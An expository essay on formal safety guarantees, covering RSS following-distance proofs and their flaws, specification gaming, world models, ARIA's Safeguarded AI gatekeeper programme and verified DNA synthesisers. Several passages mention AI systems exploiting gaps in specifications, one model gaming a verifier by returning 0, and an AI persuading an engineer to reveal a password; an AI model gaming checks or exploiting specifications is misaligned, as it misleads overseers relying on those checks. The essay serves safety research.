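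Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) formalises the legal idea of a duty of care, so that a car which follows its rules never causes an accident. It is not meant to prove that the car will never be in one, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can do nothing to stop them all from hitting it. The first rule is "Do not hit someone from behind."

To follow this rule, a car needs to know how much room to leave. The worst case is that the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can while the car behind is speeding up. The smallest safe distance, d, is:

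```
d  =  v_r·ρ  +  ½·a·ρ²  +  (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_r)  −  v_f² / (2·b_f)
```

If the result is negative, d is 0. The symbols mean:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v_r | Speed of the rear car | 30 m/s |
| v_f | Speed of the front car | 30 m/s |
| ρ | Time the rear car takes to respond | 1 s |
| a | Greatest acceleration of the rear car during that time | 3 m/s² |
| b_r | Least braking by the rear car after it responds | 4 or 6 m/s² |
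| b_f | Greatest braking by the front car | 8 m/s² |

In the example, the rear car travels 31.5 metres before it responds and reaches 33 m/s. The third term is the distance it then needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car travels before it stops:

```
b_r = 4:    31.5 + 136.1 − 56.3  ≈  111 m
b_r = 6:    31.5 +  90.8 − 56.3  =   66 m
```

The theorem holds for both values. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² is safe at 66 metres. But if the designers enter 6 and the car can brake at only 4, it will follow at 66 metres and hit the car in front at about 19 m/s, or 69 km/h, even though the proof and the software contain no mistakes.

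Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend this from a single emergency to a whole journey. They call a situation dangerous when the distance is less than d. From that moment, the rear car may accelerate by at most a during the response time, and must then brake by at least b_r until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. Once stopped, it must not set off while the situation is dangerous. The journey begins in a safe situation, and each dangerous period ends without a collision, so by induction the rear car never hits the car in front.

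They also chose their definitions so that a car can consider every other car separately, work out how much acceleration each one allows, and obey the strictest limit. If the rules also required a car to speed up when another approached quickly from behind, the first car might have to accelerate for one car and brake for another. The proof would then have to cover all the cars at once and would be much harder.

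### What the proof assumes about the road

b_f is an assumed limit on how hard other drivers will brake, and the rear car can't measure it. A very high value is more likely to hold, but it increases the required following distance. If b_f were infinite, a car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, and the 66 metres in the example would become 122. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values because the values determine what each driver may assume about the others.

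Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined the physics behind the formula in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*. Intel, which then owned Mobileye, funded the project. How hard a car can brake depends on its brakes and tyres and on the road's surface, slope and curve. On a snowy road, the front car can be braking on a cleared track while the rear car, slightly to the side, is on ice. At 25 m/s, a rear car on ice needs a following distance of more than half a kilometre if the front car is on a good surface. A car that always kept that distance would be safer, but hardly anyone would want to use it.

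They propose dividing driving conditions into many small regions, such as "flat and dry" or "possible ice on a slope", each with its own limits on braking. People can then prove a safe distance for each region, and the car chooses a region from the weather, the map and its sensors. If the temperature is near freezing, for instance, it can assume a bridge is icy before it detects any ice. The proofs remain exact, but the car may still choose the wrong region. It must be able to tell the regions apart for the approach to work, so the car might have to test its own brakes from time to time.

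Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula misses some collisions because it compares only where the two cars stop. Suppose the rear car has the better brakes, with b_r = 8 and b_f = 4, and the other values stay the same. The rear car needs 99.6 metres to stop and the front car 112.5, so the formula gives a safe distance of 0. But the rear car responds late and gains 9.6 metres on the front car before their speeds match. If they start less than 9.6 metres apart, they collide while both are still moving. Koopman and colleagues add a calculation for such cases, and *Towards a Complete Safety Framework for Longitudinal Driving* offers a more general framework that covers them.

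The original proof uses the condition that b_r is less than b_f, but the theorem's statement omits it. A proof assistant would have rejected the proof until the condition was stated. It would also have rejected a mistake that Braun (2018) describes in *Minimum safe distance*. The mistake, in the first version of the original paper, made the distance too long by ½·a·ρ², or 1.5 metres in the example. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later gave a machine-checked proof of RSS for cars travelling one behind the other.

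*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) makes a different criticism, that Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety* (RSS) uses precise equations for motion but states its rules in ordinary language, so people can't derive the rules' logical consequences. The paper proposes expressing the rules in a logic of obligations and permissions. This matters most when rules conflict. For example, RSS requires a car to swerve across a lane marking to avoid a sudden obstacle, unless that would cause another collision.

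None of these repairs would help if the assumed value for the brakes were wrong, and none can make RSS guarantee more than it was designed to. *Vision Zero* (2019), which adapts RSS to assist human drivers, claims formal guarantees of safety when everyone on the road follows the rules. Those guarantees don't cover a crash caused by a drunk driver, but people want to get home unhurt even when someone else is at fault.

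### Optimising against a specification

A safety specification limits what a system may do, while a reward usually determines which permitted actions it chooses. Suppose a delivery company uses an AI system to plan its vans' routes and rewards it for fast deliveries. The specification forbids speeding and driving through red lights, but nobody thought to forbid driving across a school playground. One in 1,000 permitted plans crosses a playground, and those plans are the fastest.

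The probability of choosing such a plan depends on how many plans the system considers:

| Plans considered | Chance that at least one crosses a playground |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

Since the system takes the fastest plan it finds, these are also the chances that a van ends up in a playground. The specification is the same in every row. A system can send a van into a playground just by searching well, without being hostile or representing the plan as a mistake.

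If crossing a playground saved no time, the chance would stay at 0.1% however long the search went on. But forbidden shortcuts usually save something, which is why people need rules against them. So when someone leaves out a safety rule, the actions it would have forbidden are quite likely to earn a high reward.

Dalrymple and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. People may find a simple stand-in for harm that agrees with their judgement in ordinary situations, but it can stop agreeing when a system optimises for it. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification for a system that plans or optimises well may have to be very accurate. The model that returned 0 for every Cowbell Packing problem showed the same effect on a small scale, and it only had to satisfy a verifier.

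The same kind of search can find errors in the world model. If the model wrongly treats an icy bridge as dry, routes over that bridge will look fast and safe, so the system will tend to choose them. It will also tend to use up safety margins. A car rewarded for short journeys gains nothing by staying further back than the 66 metres its specification requires, so it has no spare stopping distance if the brakes are slightly worse than the designers assumed.

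The proposal includes some protection against this. A system should be able to satisfy a safety specification completely and then gain nothing by pushing further, unlike a system maximising a reward that can always grow. People can also limit how long the system runs before they verify it again, and monitor whether the world is behaving as the model predicts. If it isn't, a simpler backup controller can take over and, for example, bring the car safely to a stop.

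### Whether people can write adequate world models

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argued in 2023 that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. As Dalrymple and colleagues describe Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, engineers would start with simple sensors, processors and memory devices, and prove from physics that each one either meets its specification or reveals tampering. They would then combine these into larger systems whose proofs rely on the proofs about the parts. The plan starts with hardware because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical effects that the proofs left out.

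In a 2024 piece on the limits of formal verification, Andrew Dickson objected that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he argued, people would struggle to measure the starting conditions accurately enough to prove much about an AI system in the real world. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this. They write that a perfect model of physics wouldn't determine whether a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on facts about human cells, which people have to learn from observation.

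The paper Omohundro co-wrote gives three replies to the general objection that the world is too complicated to model. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. This works if people know roughly how wrong the model might be. It helps much less with a possibility nobody has thought of, such as the moon rising over the radar at Thule.

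A second reply is that the most dangerous AI systems would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, and if they can do that, accurate world models must be possible. But the proposal needs a model that people can check, and a system's model might be accurate without being readable by anyone. A proof of safety also has to cover every course of events the system might bring about, while carrying out a plan requires predicting only one.

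Finally, they point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, and it is the best argument for writing one, even if nobody ever completes the proofs. But people may hear "guarantee" and forget the assumptions, as some of Galois's clients forgot the caveats about the company's proofs.

### Keeping proof for software

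Some researchers who apply formal methods to AI security accept much of this criticism but still want more proofs. They would prove properties of ordinary software, where people can often state what a function should compute. They would give up on specifying human values, because they expect a capable optimiser to exploit any such specification. They also see little prospect of proving useful properties of a large neural network, because the proofs would take too many resources.

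On this view, proofs should protect the software around an AI system, such as the programs that control access to its servers or keep it inside a restricted environment. People could also refuse to run an AI system's code without a proof that the code meets a specification they wrote. An attacker might still get in by measuring a processor's timing or power use, so a proof would be one layer of protection among several.

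This avoids the need to define harm, but Dodds's argument that most software has no agreed specification still applies.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave feedback on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has called formal verification overrated and argues that relying on it alone may not make AI safe. Dalrymple and colleagues would partly agree, since they recommend funding tests and other methods alongside proofs. They disagree with him about how much those other methods can achieve, because they don't think any number of tests can justify enough confidence in a very capable system.

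### How the Safeguarded AI programme changed

Safeguarded AI is a research programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), was subtitled "constructing guaranteed safety". The programme aimed to demonstrate AI systems with mathematical guarantees in areas where mistakes have serious consequences. It also aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should act on the world only through a "gatekeeper", which would check the AI's outputs against a specification.

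In November 2025 the programme dropped the part that would have paid a team to train specialised AI systems. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. As the first demonstration, he proposed a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections that water systems, power grids and air traffic control now use.

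Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, a new thesis from May 2026 with the same title, confirms the change of direction:

| | Original thesis | Revised thesis |
|---|---|---|
| £18 million | Training AI systems for the task | Tools for writing, storing and checking formal models and proofs |
| International agreement on gatekeepers | A main goal | Less likely to come in time |
| Route to safety | Powerful AI acts only through gatekeepers | Society becomes more resilient, starting with cybersecurity |

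Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter that can carry a crew. The current programme is a bet that AI will make such proofs practical for larger systems.

The revised programme still includes possible applications in the physical world, such as medical devices, energy grids and clinical trials, and still aims to express specifications such as an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. The AI system that prescribed drug A would pass if its harm were measured against doing nothing. For scientific models of uncertain subjects such as the climate, Ammann suggests the aim may have to change from correctness to consistency, which is close to the wording Smith recommended in 1985.

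Ammann also expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over more of the proofs. Part of the programme therefore develops ways to help people draft and audit both, for example by showing them edge cases and hidden assumptions. Another part studies how people who disagree about acceptable risks could agree on a specification. This is the question Smith raised about whose intention a program should satisfy.

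The new direction is partly a response to faster AI progress and less hope of an international agreement, so it doesn't show that world models for gatekeepers are impossible to write. But it directs funding to areas where specifications are easiest to write, and it should produce something useful even if nobody finds a good definition of harm.

### Which risks bounded domains cover

A verified firewall would protect a water system from attacks that exploit the firewall's code, whether the attacker was a criminal or an AI system. It wouldn't stop an AI system from persuading an engineer to reveal a password, or from giving thousands of patients bad advice. How much bounded proofs can contribute to AI safety therefore depends on how many serious dangers have to pass through something people can specify.

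Machines that make DNA are a good test, because anyone who wanted to build a dangerous virus might need one. Tegmark and Omohundro include DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens among the easier goals. For a fixed list of sequences, the property is short:

```
∀ s:  makes(machine, s)  →  s ∉ forbidden
```

The definition of "makes" would need a model of the machine, but no theory of disease. However, an AI system that is good at biology might design a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list, or order harmless-looking fragments for somebody to join later. To exclude those too, the specification would have to forbid every sequence that could help cause serious disease, and the world model would have to predict which sequences those are. Dalrymple and colleagues include a system of this kind among their examples, with a world model that relates molecules' structure to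 their effects on health.

The fixed list is still worth enforcing because it blocks the known pathogens and would take far less work. Biologists could extend it as they learn more without changing the theorem.
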